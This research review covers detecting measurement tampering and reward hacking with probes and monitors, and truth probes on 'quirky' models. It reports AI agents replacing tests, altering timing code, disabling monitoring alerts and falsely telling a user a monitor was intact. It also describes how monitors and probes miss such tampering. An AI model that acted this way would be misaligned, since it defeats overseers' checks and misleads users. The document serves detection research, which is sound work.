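| Generated stories | 3,825 | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91–0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75–0.84 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77–0.80 |

The forecasts matter because a detector can only extract information the predictor has. On the diamond programs and the stories, the predictor usually predicts the measurements accurately, including those that tampering has falsified. On the other two datasets it often doesn't, so a detector that fails there may have had little information to extract. The code problems were so hard that even a 16-billion-parameter model had trouble predicting the test results until the researchers added many easy problems written by AI.

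### Five ways to find the fakes

The predictor is a pretrained language model with small linear classifiers attached, one for each measurement and one for the combined result, "all measurements are positive". Training on both sets adjusts the whole network until it predicts these results well. Its activations then contain a direction for the combined result, which is what a human simulator would report. They may also contain a direction for the truth, which a detector has to find without labels that distinguish it from the combined result.

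The simplest approach is to fine-tune the original language model, training it further on the trusted set to predict the combined result, in the hope that it learns the truth. It might do so if the truth is easier to compute, but predicting the combined result fits the trusted labels just as well. A variant keeps the predictor fixed and trains only a new probe on the trusted examples. Another baseline uses the predictor's forecast as the score, in case the predictor is slightly less confident when a pass depends on tampering.

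Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed tampering attempts to detect successful ones. If the shine check passes and the hardness check fails, something has probably interfered with the vault. A probe on the predictor's activations learns to separate untrusted examples with mixed results from trusted examples, in which nobody tampers. Training excludes untrusted examples whose measurements all agree. The probe then scores the examples in which every check passes. This works if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations in the predictor. Christiano helped devise this method and exclusion fine-tuning.

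Dirtiness probing doesn't need mixed results. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, even though the untrusted group gives real and fake positives the same label (8,000 real and 2,000 fake in the diamond data). If the predictor represents the fakes as more unusual than the real positives, the probe should assign them a higher probability of being untrusted, which separates them from the real ones.

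Probing after concept erasure removes the unwanted direction first. The researchers take the average activations of untrusted positives and subtract the average activations of untrusted negatives, the examples with at least one failed measurement. Call the difference d, and let n be d scaled to length 1. They replace each activation vector z with

z − (z·n)n,

which erases whatever z contains along that direction. If the two averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), for example, then d = (3, 0) and n = (1, 0), and an activation vector of (2.5, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7). A probe then trains on the trusted examples using what is left. Since no linear probe can now read off the combined result, the hope is that the new probe will settle on the truth.

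Exclusion fine-tuning changes the predictor itself. It assumes that the predictor separately computes whether the diamond is there and whether somebody has tampered with a particular check, and that either can lead it to forecast a pass. The researchers keep training the forecasts of individual checks on all the examples, so that the network has to retain both computations. They train the combined forecast on everything except the untrusted examples in which all checks pass. In the remaining examples, every check passes only if the diamond is there, so the combined forecast can be accurate without using the signs of tampering.

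### What worked in 2023

On the diamond programs, all four of the more elaborate methods beat the simple baselines. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 in one of the analyses, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later reran part of the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), and they cite 0.95 as the original result for probing for evidence of tampering.

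Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to the ground-truth probe, and elsewhere that four techniques almost match it. The scores support the second description. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the best method was at most 0.07 below the ground-truth probe, and exclusion fine-tuning at most 0.11. But differences near the top of the scale matter in practice, because a detector with a score of 0.93 ranks 7% of pairs the wrong way round, seven times as many as one with a score of 0.99.

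The detector's scores can also be used to flag fakes, at least on this dataset. The researchers assumed that the scores formed two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives, and fitted the curves without using the true labels. They then set a threshold meant to let 5% of the fakes through. In practice, 3.8% got through with probing for evidence of tampering and 3.5% with dirtiness probing. The researchers warn that real data may have several clusters of scores instead of two.

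Daniels and colleagues report that probing for evidence of tampering again did best on the generated stories, scoring 0.86. Dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure did somewhat worse. The ground-truth probe was almost perfect, so the predictor's activations contained much more information about the truth than these methods extracted. Exclusion fine-tuning failed, and probes trained on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5. Whatever feature those probes had learned was more common among the fakes, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real positives.

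Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines on text properties but stayed clearly below the ground-truth probe. No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the methods or the data caused these failures. Mixed measurements are common in both datasets even without tampering. For example, an ordinary wrong function may pass three tests and fail two. Mixed results therefore give little evidence to a method that treats them as a sign of tampering.

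It is also unclear why the successful methods worked. A simpler form of exclusion fine-tuning, using only the part of the training that leaves out the untrusted positives, scored 0.90, about the same as the full method. The researchers therefore doubt their own explanation of why the method works on the diamond programs.

Another test replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and common words in the templates, with random letters. The predictor's forecasts hardly got worse (one AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 and the other from 0.93 to 0.92), and the detectors did about as well as before. The predictor apparently relied mostly on patterns in the dataset, and hardly at all on what it had previously learned about Python. The detectors also performed about equally well on actions from templates the predictor had never seen, so the predictor had learned more than the individual templates.

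### A later attempt without the telltale failures

Daniels and colleagues reran the diamond and story tests with similar models and added their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They designed ACE for situations in which two concepts always coincide in the training data but later diverge, as in ARC's tie between reporters.

ACE trains two classifiers to fit the labels on the trusted examples. It then finds the untrusted examples on which the classifiers are most likely to disagree, and trains the classifiers to disagree confidently on those. As this repeats, two classifiers that differed only vaguely should learn two distinct concepts.

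In the vault, one of the two classifiers should track whether all the checks pass (the human simulator) and the other whether the diamond is there (the direct translator). If the AI never tampers when the diamond is there, they can disagree only when the checks pass and the diamond is gone. ACE therefore tries to find both classifiers and keeps the one that outputs "no" when they disagree.

Probing for evidence of tampering still scored highest in this comparison, averaging 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories over eight runs. These scores are higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 from 2023. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the predictors were trained explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets directly. ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamond programs and did much better than the baselines on the stories.

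ACE did this without using any measurements from the untrusted set. That could be valuable against an AI so skilled that its tampering attempts never fail halfway, since it would leave no mixed results for a probe to learn from. But ACE needs an estimate of how often the two concepts disagree. The researchers assumed a minimum of 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes. A vault's owner would not know this figure, and on other datasets ACE did poorly when the assumed minimum was higher than the true rate. The classifiers can also satisfy the method by disagreeing about something irrelevant.

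Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, tries to flag outputs that come from unusual processing inside a network. Exclusion fine-tuning is based on a similar intuition. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has tested anomaly detectors on models trained to make mistakes, but not on the tampering datasets.

### A probe for what the overseer would notice

The benchmark also produced a small example of the failure that ARC predicted. Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories in which the text given to the predictor states whether the auditor's measurements will conflict and whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering, so the predictor no longer has to work this out. Probing for evidence of tampering, the best method on the original stories, failed on this version.

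The labels that train this probe fit two features equally well: "somebody is tampering" and "the overseer would find evidence of tampering". Both are true in the examples with mixed results and false in the trusted examples. They differ when tampering succeeds completely, because then the overseer finds nothing. Roger and colleagues think the added statement made the feature about the overseer so prominent that the probe learned it instead.

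Training a new model on the same labels worked much better, and some variants reached 0.9 to 0.95. This is probably because the original predictor, unlike the new model, had already learned to track whether evidence would turn up, which helped it forecast the measurements.

Roger and colleagues point out that it is unrealistic for a plan to specify whether it will leave evidence. But a capable predictor might well work out what an inspector would find, because forecasting an inspection includes forecasting its findings. If so, the method could get worse as predictors improve, and good results on small models would be a poor guide to its performance on large ones.

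### How real is the tampering?

No AI tampered with sensors in these experiments. The researchers wrote the vault templates by hand and told GPT-4 which schemes to put into the stories. If a detector helped to judge the plans in ARC's vault, the search would also favour plans that evade the detector. Roger and colleagues did not select for evasion. They proposed that later work train an AI with an incentive to tamper, then test whether the detectors still work. Other researchers have since studied AI agents that tamper unprompted.

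An AI trained to pass inspections would also learn to avoid mixed results, because they reveal the tampering, so its data would contain many successful fakes and few failed attempts. The diamond dataset, by contrast, has 3,000 programs with mixed results and only 2,000 fakes, which gives a probe that learns from failures plenty of examples. To make up the shortage, Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for mixed results and collect its failures in a safe environment.

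People can also understand the tricks. A programmer can trace the sample with the rock in a minute, and the 76 hard templates resemble ARC's hundred software vulnerabilities. The overseer lacks only the labels. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to a direct question, so asking a strong model would have solved that dataset from the start. Roger and colleagues fine-tuned small models instead because they expect direct questions to fail in the cases that matter most. A model that has learned from human writing has never seen "is the diamond there?" paired with an answer that required superhuman understanding, so it may well reply with what people would think.

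### Is tampering the easy part of the problem?

Roger and colleagues consider tampering the best place to start on eliciting latent knowledge, given its combined importance and tractability. They expect it to be easier than the general problem for two reasons, both of which apply only when there are several measurements, or one rich measurement such as a video.

Roger and colleagues' main reason is that failed tampering tends to leave traces. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the footage doesn't match, whereas if a plan without tampering fails, the diamond is lost and both cameras show an empty pedestal. Even when tampering succeeds, a predictor may represent the plan as one that could have left such traces, and probing for evidence of tampering relies on this representation. They are unsure whether every kind of tampering has this property, or even whether they can define the property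 coherently. Probing also doesn't help if someone other than the AI attacks the sensors, because an AI that successfully defends the cameras then looks much like one that has tampered with them.

They also expect measurements to agree for different reasons in honest and dishonest cases. A diamond that is there makes all the checks pass, but if it is missing, something else has to make them agree. A hypothetical robot that knows only how the predictor works on trusted examples could follow the predictor's calculation for the shine check and then guess the result of the hardness check. If the calculation uses the usual step for "there is a diamond", the robot can expect the hardness check to pass too. If the shine result came about in some unfamiliar way, the robot has no basis for a guess, which is a warning. The argument assumes that the predictor uses the same step for a diamond in familiar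 and unfamiliar situations, which may not hold if there is an ontology mismatch.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* compares tampering detection with the broader hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will outperform those labels. Experiments on the broader problem have not found techniques that reliably improve results, which the essay treats as some evidence that no general method exists. Tampering has more specific structure that a method could exploit.

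The usefulness of a solution depends on how many tasks have suitable measurements. Roger and colleagues think detecting tampering would be enough for narrow elicitation in nearly all ordinary cases, provided the measurements are reliable when nobody tampers with them. In their example, an AI runs a power plant. The failures to worry about are concrete and appear quickly, such as buying electricity instead of generating it or hacking the meters, and more meters would help catch them.

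A researcher who had used the benchmark objected online that robust and redundant measurements can't be constructed for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Roger and colleagues concede part of this. Their approach covers only short-term outcomes that are clear to humans, and some of these would be hard or expensive to measure several times over. It would not reveal, for instance, that an AI was quietly doing poor alignment research if people can recognise good research only once the whole problem is solved. The objection seems right about such research, but it applies less to ARC's vault, where the question is about a physical object and the owner can install as many cameras as he likes.

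The same researcher found tampering hard to define and was disappointed that others had made so little use of the datasets. The paper had only two citations at the time. The results on the diamond programs therefore come from a few small models and very few research groups.

### Which conditions the experiments met

The experiments meet the clean labels condition. The detectors used no true labels from the untrusted sets, although Roger and colleagues did use such labels to decide which techniques to feature. The experiments also meet the tie condition, because on trusted examples a forecast of the measurements fits the labels exactly as well as the truth does. They do not meet the novelty condition, but this case does not require it. It is unproven whether they meet the use condition. Tracking the diamond should help a predictor forecast the checks, and the ground-truth probe shows that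 the stories' predictor contained the relevant information. But Roger and colleagues say that no simple test can confirm that the predictor computes the truth while making its forecasts, and the results with scrambled code add to the doubt. The benchmark is a partial counterpart of sensor tampering in the vault because it lacks only firm evidence of use.

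## Can probes detect tampering that AI agents do unprompted?

Researchers wrote the tampering in the vault datasets, but AI agents now tamper without being told to. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, writing and running code. Automatic tests usually check the result. An agent that can't solve the task sometimes changes the tests, or writes code that detects the test cases and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way nobody intended.

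Agents have also interfered with the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two such incidents, which OpenAI described in October 2026. On October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, assigned to migrate a program, removed the program's link to a monitoring system so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

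Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. Still, the false statement was about a plain fact in the agent's own recent work, and ARC wanted a reporter that would answer questions about such facts truthfully.

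### How a coding agent differs from the vault

In a coding task, the tests correspond to the vault's sensors and a working program to the diamond. If an agent replaces the tests, the overseer sees passing tests, but the program may not work. The incentive is also the same, since training an agent to pass tests favours any action that makes them pass.

However, a coding agent chooses and carries out its own plan, whereas the vault's predictor only forecasts. The agent can also describe what it did, truthfully or not. ARC asks whether the diamond is there, but most probes for reward hacking look for signs that the agent cheated. An agent needs to know something about a test to replace it, but it doesn't need to know whether its own program works, so it may have no latent knowledge of the outcome.

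The tampering is also much easier to see than in the vault, because a coding agent leaves a transcript of every command and edit. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed transcripts and marked the reward hacks they found. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated process generated the transcripts, so the hacks may have been easier to spot than those of an agent trying to hide them.

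### METR's collection of transcripts

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. The collection contains 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

The researchers searched existing transcripts for unusually high or otherwise anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". They also used AI models to look for candidates. People then reviewed every transcript that received a label for bad behaviour. The researchers found 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, 32 cases of agents giving up early, 15 of agents reasoning about elements of the task, and 34 of miscellaneous behaviour such as remarking that the task was a test. Some transcripts have more than one label.

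Of the 1,676 MALT transcripts that show bad behaviour, 1,505 come from agents that METR had told to misbehave, mainly by sabotaging a task or deliberately doing badly. Only about 10% are unprompted, and the 103 reward hacks make up less than 1% of the whole collection. Prompting agents to hack their rewards did not work well, so METR has few examples of the behaviour that most resembles sensor tampering. METR warns that these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because of how it selected the transcripts.

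METR used the collection to test monitors that only read text, each a language model instructed to score transcripts for signs of cheating. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking and caught 87% of the hacks with false alarms on 5% of honest transcripts. Hiding the agent's written reasoning made little difference, although few of the hacks came with any. METR suspects it mattered little because a reward hack has to appear in what the agent does, such as the code it writes.

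The monitors still missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent had to make a program run faster and instead altered the clock that measured its speed, a change that a person can see in the code. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a cheating score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR thinks better instructions and more capable monitors would prevent many such failures.

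### Probes and AI judges on the same hacks

MALT contains no activations, so researchers who train probes mostly use small open models that they can run themselves.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. The model earned a reward if its code passed the tests, but a loophole let it replace the function that ran them. The problems contained a hint about the loophole but no request to use it. On the standard set of problems, the model learned to exploit the loophole in every training run. According to *Steering RL Training*, an earlier post about this work, this took about 80 to 100 training steps.

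Wong and colleagues trained one probe on examples of this hack, which the testing program labelled automatically, and another on other deceptive behaviour, such as flattery and deliberate underperformance. For comparison, they gave larger language models the problem and the answer and asked them to judge whether the answer was a reward hack. They repeated the comparison in two other settings. In one, a medical assistant could earn some reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a biography writer could earn more by making up details. The table gives AUROC scores.

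| Behaviour | Probe trained on this behaviour | Probe trained on other data | AI judges reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the tests | 0.983 | 0.84 | 0.820–0.909 |
| Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis | 0.911 | 0.65 | 0.665–0.694 |
| Inventing biographical details | 0.918 | 0.68 | 0.642–0.658 |

Probes trained on the behaviour they had to detect beat every judge. The deception probe's results better indicate how well probes detect unseen tampering, because its training data contained no replaced tests. It scored 0.84, which placed it above two of the four judges and below the other two. It caught only 51% of the hacks when its threshold allowed false alarms on about a tenth of honest answers. The scores come from test sets of different sizes, so the small differences between the deception probe and the weaker judges mean little. Nobody had yet used these probes in training, which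 can make a probe's readings less reliable.

The biographies are the most interesting case, because a reader can't tell a plausible invented date from a real one without looking it up. The probe may have detected that the model was inventing facts, or it could have learned to recognise the style of the hacked biographies, which were packed with dates in brackets and lists of examples. This test also had only 93 biographies for the probe trained on the behaviour.

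The judges always received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole, while the coding probe learned from thousands of labelled examples of it. The probe's better score could therefore come mostly from those examples rather than from its access to the model's internals. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples would distinguish between these explanations.

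### Does a probe add anything to the text?

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with up to three turns per attempt. They used another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge most of the attempts for shortcuts such as weakened tests or memorised answers, and a simple rule to label the rest as honest. A person who checked 305 of the labels agreed with 97% of them.

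The best probe that used only activations from when the agent wrote the code scores each piece of text with the same kind of weighted sum as a linear truth probe. It then averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious lines can stand out in a long program. Jiang and colleagues tested it on new problems and calculated the AUROC separately for each one, so a detector could not score well just by recognising problems where the agent is more likely to cheat.

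The probe scored 0.987. A simple classifier using 22 features of the finished files, such as how many test cases had disappeared, scored 0.985, which is statistically indistinguishable from the probe's score. A language model judge given instructions but no labelled examples scored 0.785. The experiment suggests that most of a probe's advantage over an AI judge can come from labelled examples.

When the agent could edit the tests, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.991 against 0.981). When it could not, and had to cheat within its own program, the probe did better (0.997 against 0.973). A detector that combined several activation readers with the text features reached 0.997 overall, so the activations added some information.

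Jiang and colleagues got a slightly higher score, 0.998, by feeding the finished files back into the model and probing its activations as it processed them, without using the activations from when the agent wrote the code. This is strong evidence that the signs of cheating were in the files. A probe on the original activations still has the practical advantage that it can raise an alarm before the files are complete. It scored 0.917 halfway through the agent's last reply and 0.949 three quarters of the way through. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish that the probe detects a shortcut before the agent takes it.

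Most of this cheating was prompted. The instructions told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and one version allowed it to print memorised answers. The researchers therefore ran the trained detectors on attempts with more neutral instructions. When the agent could still edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, about as often as before. When it couldn't edit them, the rate fell from about 22% to 0.9%. The probe scored 0.978 in both cases, but the second included only 37 shortcuts. These tests cover new problems and new instructions, but the kinds of cheating are the same as in training.

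The choice of label also had a large effect. When the agent could edit the tests, a probe trained to detect attempted shortcuts scored 0.981 at detecting them. The same type of probe scored 0.650 on this task when its training labels marked only successful shortcuts, because those labels treated failed attempts to cheat as honest work.

The post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* gives an extreme example of visible cheating, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a deliberately faulty mathematics checker. The probe detected the hack almost perfectly on new data. But it added almost nothing, because the hack was copying a number from the question, which anyone reading the answer could see.

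### Longer transcripts and altered models

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied much longer agent runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, using 103 transcripts of up to 120 turns from Qwen3.5-27B. The programming tasks had deliberately wrong tests, so the agent could pass them only by cheating, which it did in 42 transcripts. A language model labelled the sentences in which the agent hacked or declined to hack, and its labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 0.784. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

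The probe is a direction in the activations that separates hacking from declining to hack. Both tend to happen just before the agent acts, and the researchers suspect that activations at that point partly reflect the end of a stretch of reasoning. A probe built to separate hacking from ordinary reasoning could pick up this signal and seem to detect cheating, so that comparison would have been less informative.

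Meek and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent hacking, not to compare their probe with a text monitor. When they limited the activations along the hacking direction, the agent cheated less without a comparable loss of ability. Directions found in coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in other kinds of task. This suggests the model uses what the direction represents.

An earlier study can't show whether activations reveal more than text, because it scored its monitor against GPT-4o's judgements of the text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking. The monitor learned to distinguish the activations of a fully hack-trained version from those of an ordinary version. On versions trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary examples, it achieved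 F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95. If the monitor had found a hack that GPT-4o missed, its score would have fallen.

### Tampering that human reviewers missed

None of these studies tested a probe on tampering that human reviewers had missed. Such a test would come closest to the vault.

The usual sources of labels make this hard to test. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, an attempt counts as cheating only if the final files contain evidence of it, so a probe that flagged a trick that left no trace there would be marked wrong. The reward hacks in MALT are likewise ones that a person recognised. METR estimates that 6% of its 8,229 unreviewed transcripts, or nearly 500, have the wrong label, but nobody has established how many of these involve tampering or how many a careful reader would overlook.

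An experimenter could get around this by using a reliable record only for scoring, such as a log of every change to the testing system. They would train a probe only on the reviewers' verdicts, then test it on transcripts that the reviewers had passed as honest but that the log showed to involve tampering. If the probe caught that tampering, the activations would contain information that the reviewers did not get from the text.

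### Which conditions these experiments met

The evidence for the use condition is better here than in the vault datasets, because Meek and colleagues changed the agent's behaviour by limiting activations along the hacking direction. But their result is about the decision to cheat, and doesn't show whether the agent knows that its program doesn't work.

Most of the probes fail the clean labels condition because they were trained on correctly labelled examples of the tampering they later had to detect. Wong and colleagues' deception probe meets it in the coding task. The tie condition holds where the labels came from a judge's reading of the text. No study tested its probe on cases where the judge's verdict was known to be wrong, so the results don't show whether a probe predicts the verdict or tracks the truth. The experiments also lack novelty, but this case doesn't require it. They are partial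 counterparts of the vault. Their tampering is more realistic than the tampering in the scripted datasets, but their overseers can usually see it.

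## Do truth probes read what is true or what someone would say?

To tell whether a probe tracks the truth or a particular person's opinion, an experimenter must test it on questions that the person gets wrong and that were not used to train the probe. This is fairly easy to set up with language models, because the same model can answer truthfully for one speaker and falsely for another.

### Alice, Bob and 96 models

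Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions. They fine-tuned eight base models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic mistakes when it contains the name Bob.

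Bob's rule depends on the set. He takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is east of Greenwich, and he credits a book to anyone who shares the author's first name. In the five arithmetic sets, he accepts a result only if it is the correct answer with its first digit increased by one, so he accepts 41 + 22 = 73 and rejects 41 + 22 = 63.

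Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice, using correct labels, then applied them to prompts with Bob. They note that the labels fit "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" equally well. The labels also fit "what the person named in the prompt would say", which is the counterpart of ARC's human simulator. On Bob's prompts, a probe contradicts the model's output if it follows the truth and agrees with it if it follows the speaker.

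Before running the experiment, the researchers considered three ways a model might store the two characters' answers. It might represent each character's knowledge only when the prompt names that character, in which case no probe could recover the truth while the model was answering as Bob. It might represent both characters' knowledge all the time. Or it might always represent the truth, or the views of some typical speaker, and adjust its output at the end to suit the character.

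The main test also uses harder questions than the training. The probes train on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stand for those that people can check, and are tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty rises with the size of the smaller number in a sum and falls with the population of a city, since models tend to know less about obscure places.

### How much of the truth the probes recovered

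An AUROC is hard to interpret here without knowing how well the model itself can do the task. Mallen and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts and tested on new prompts of the same kind. The floor is the AUROC, scored against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels from Bob's prompts. Both probes use the model's final layer. A probe that predicted Bob's labels would recover about 0% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and one that predicted the truth as well from Bob's prompts as from Alice's would recover 100%.

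On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. After training on Alice's easy questions, the best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% of the gap when training and testing covered questions of every difficulty. This probe uses contrast pairs. The model processes each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and the probe receives both sets of activations.

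Probes could recover the correct answer almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862, and one trained the same way on Alice's scored 0.867. In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts did not follow the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's. The models apparently represented something of both characters' answers whichever name appeared, although probes on the later layers sometimes followed the output.

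The results behind these averages vary widely between sets. Fine-tuning hardly taught the models Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors, so the gap between floor and ceiling is tiny there, and dividing by it produces absurd values, such as −276% for authors. On the science questions, the probes recovered only 40% of the gap. The wording of the prompts also mattered. For one model, Mistral 7B, replacing the single template with a mixture of ten or more lowered the average over all the probing methods from 63% to 41%, though the best method lost only four points.

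Recovery was higher in more capable base models, which is encouraging for larger systems. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment on a different architecture, the recurrent model Mamba, which compresses what it has processed so far into a fixed-size state. Probes trained on Alice's prompts again followed the correct answer in Bob's.

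### Sums and sentences

The use condition depends on whether a model needs the truth to answer as Bob, and the 12 sets differ in this respect. Two of them illustrate the difference well.

The inference set asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bob looks only for words such as "not", "no" and "never" in the second sentence. Given "The man is asleep" and "The man is not awake", he answers "contradict" because of the "not". A model can imitate him perfectly without using the meaning of either sentence.

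The addition task has no such shortcut. To judge whether 73 is Bob's answer to 41 + 22, the model has to add the numbers to get 63 and then account for Bob's error in the first digit. A network could conceivably learn to compute Bob's sum directly, so this doesn't prove that it represents the true one. But it can't answer as Bob without using the two numbers being added, which also determine the true sum.

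| | Addition | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's rule | True sum with the first digit raised by one | Presence of a negation word |
| Does the model need the truth to imitate Bob? | Yes, or an equivalent calculation | No |
| AUROC of a probe that follows Bob | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | 92% | 98% |
| Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard | 81% | 86% |

The best overall method, shown in the last two rows, recovered slightly more of the gap on inference, where Bob's answers make no use of the truth. A high score on that set is therefore not evidence that the model relied on what the probe found. The same network also has to answer for Alice, so it may work out how the sentences are related whichever name is in the prompt. Inference is also a weaker test of whether a probe reads the truth or Bob's answer. Bob's cue often leads to the right answer, so a probe that followed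 him would still score 0.67 on inference, whereas on addition it would rank most pairs the wrong way round.

Addition has its own weakness because its prompts give the sum first and the name last, while the inference prompts begin with the name. These models process text from left to right, so their activations on the digits cannot depend on who will answer. A model can finish much of the arithmetic before it reaches Bob's name. The inference set is therefore the harder test of whether the truth remains readable once a model has begun to answer as Bob, though addition better tests whether the model needs the truth to answer as him.

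Mallen and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model uses the directions that probes find. They reflected the activations across a plane at right angles to a probe's direction, which in effect swaps "true" and "false", and measured how much this disturbed Bob's answers. Reflecting along the direction from the average false statement to the average true one had a much larger effect than using the directions found by logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where this probe transferred best from Alice to Bob.

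### A detector of untrustworthy answers

The same study also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags unusual questions but doesn't recover their answers. The researchers fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the scores that probes on every layer gave to Alice's easy questions. A new question counts as more anomalous the farther its scores lie from the centre of the curve, adjusted for the curve's shape. This detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of Bob's behaviour.

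The detector may simply be noticing an unfamiliar name, since "Bob" never occurs in the data that defines what is normal. The results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. A detector of names should work equally well on every dataset, but the same probes gave near-perfect detection on arithmetic and scored only 0.75 on the science questions, where Bob and Alice behave much more alike. Still, a vault's owner could not count on a visible difference, such as a new name, between the scenes where an AI's reports are true and those where they are false. An AI that had always reported what the overseer would believe would be doing nothing unusual when the overseer was finally wrong.

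### Perfect aliasing

Probes on quirky models mostly followed the truth, although the labels did not require it. Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the same kind of training can produce the opposite result, and gives a simple explanation of why the labels can't prevent it.

The experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag with the value 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, with new letters every time, so that a probe can't do well by predicting a fixed symbol.

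| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |

On every trial with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained on these trials to detect the truth therefore receives the same data as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, and the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this agreement between labels perfect aliasing. It is a smaller version of ARC's tie, with "what the model ought to say here" in place of "what the overseer would believe".

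On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Suppose the probe gives a higher score to a trial whose true bit is 1 than to a trial whose true bit is 0. It has ranked the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer. Every pair with different true bits counts towards one AUROC and against the other, except that a tie counts as half towards each. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

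Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it gave every rival a false answer. On rival trials, a probe trained only on the allies' data scored an average of 0.006 at the final layer over three training runs. On the same activations, a probe trained on both allies and rivals, with correct labels, scored 1.000 in all three runs. Anyone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the secret or had stopped representing it.

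The ally-trained probe read the true bit correctly in the middle layers, as the probes on quirky models had done, and reversed only in later layers. It also stayed above chance, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969, in two other models that had learned to give rivals the same value every time. The labels alone therefore don't determine the outcome, which depends on something else about the model and the fitting procedure.

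In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared two probes, one trained on that wording's ally trials and the other trained on the ally trials of a reference wording and then left unchanged. Both were right about every ally trial in the validation data, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An overseer who could check only the ally trials would have had no grounds for preferring either probe.

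### What the repair requires

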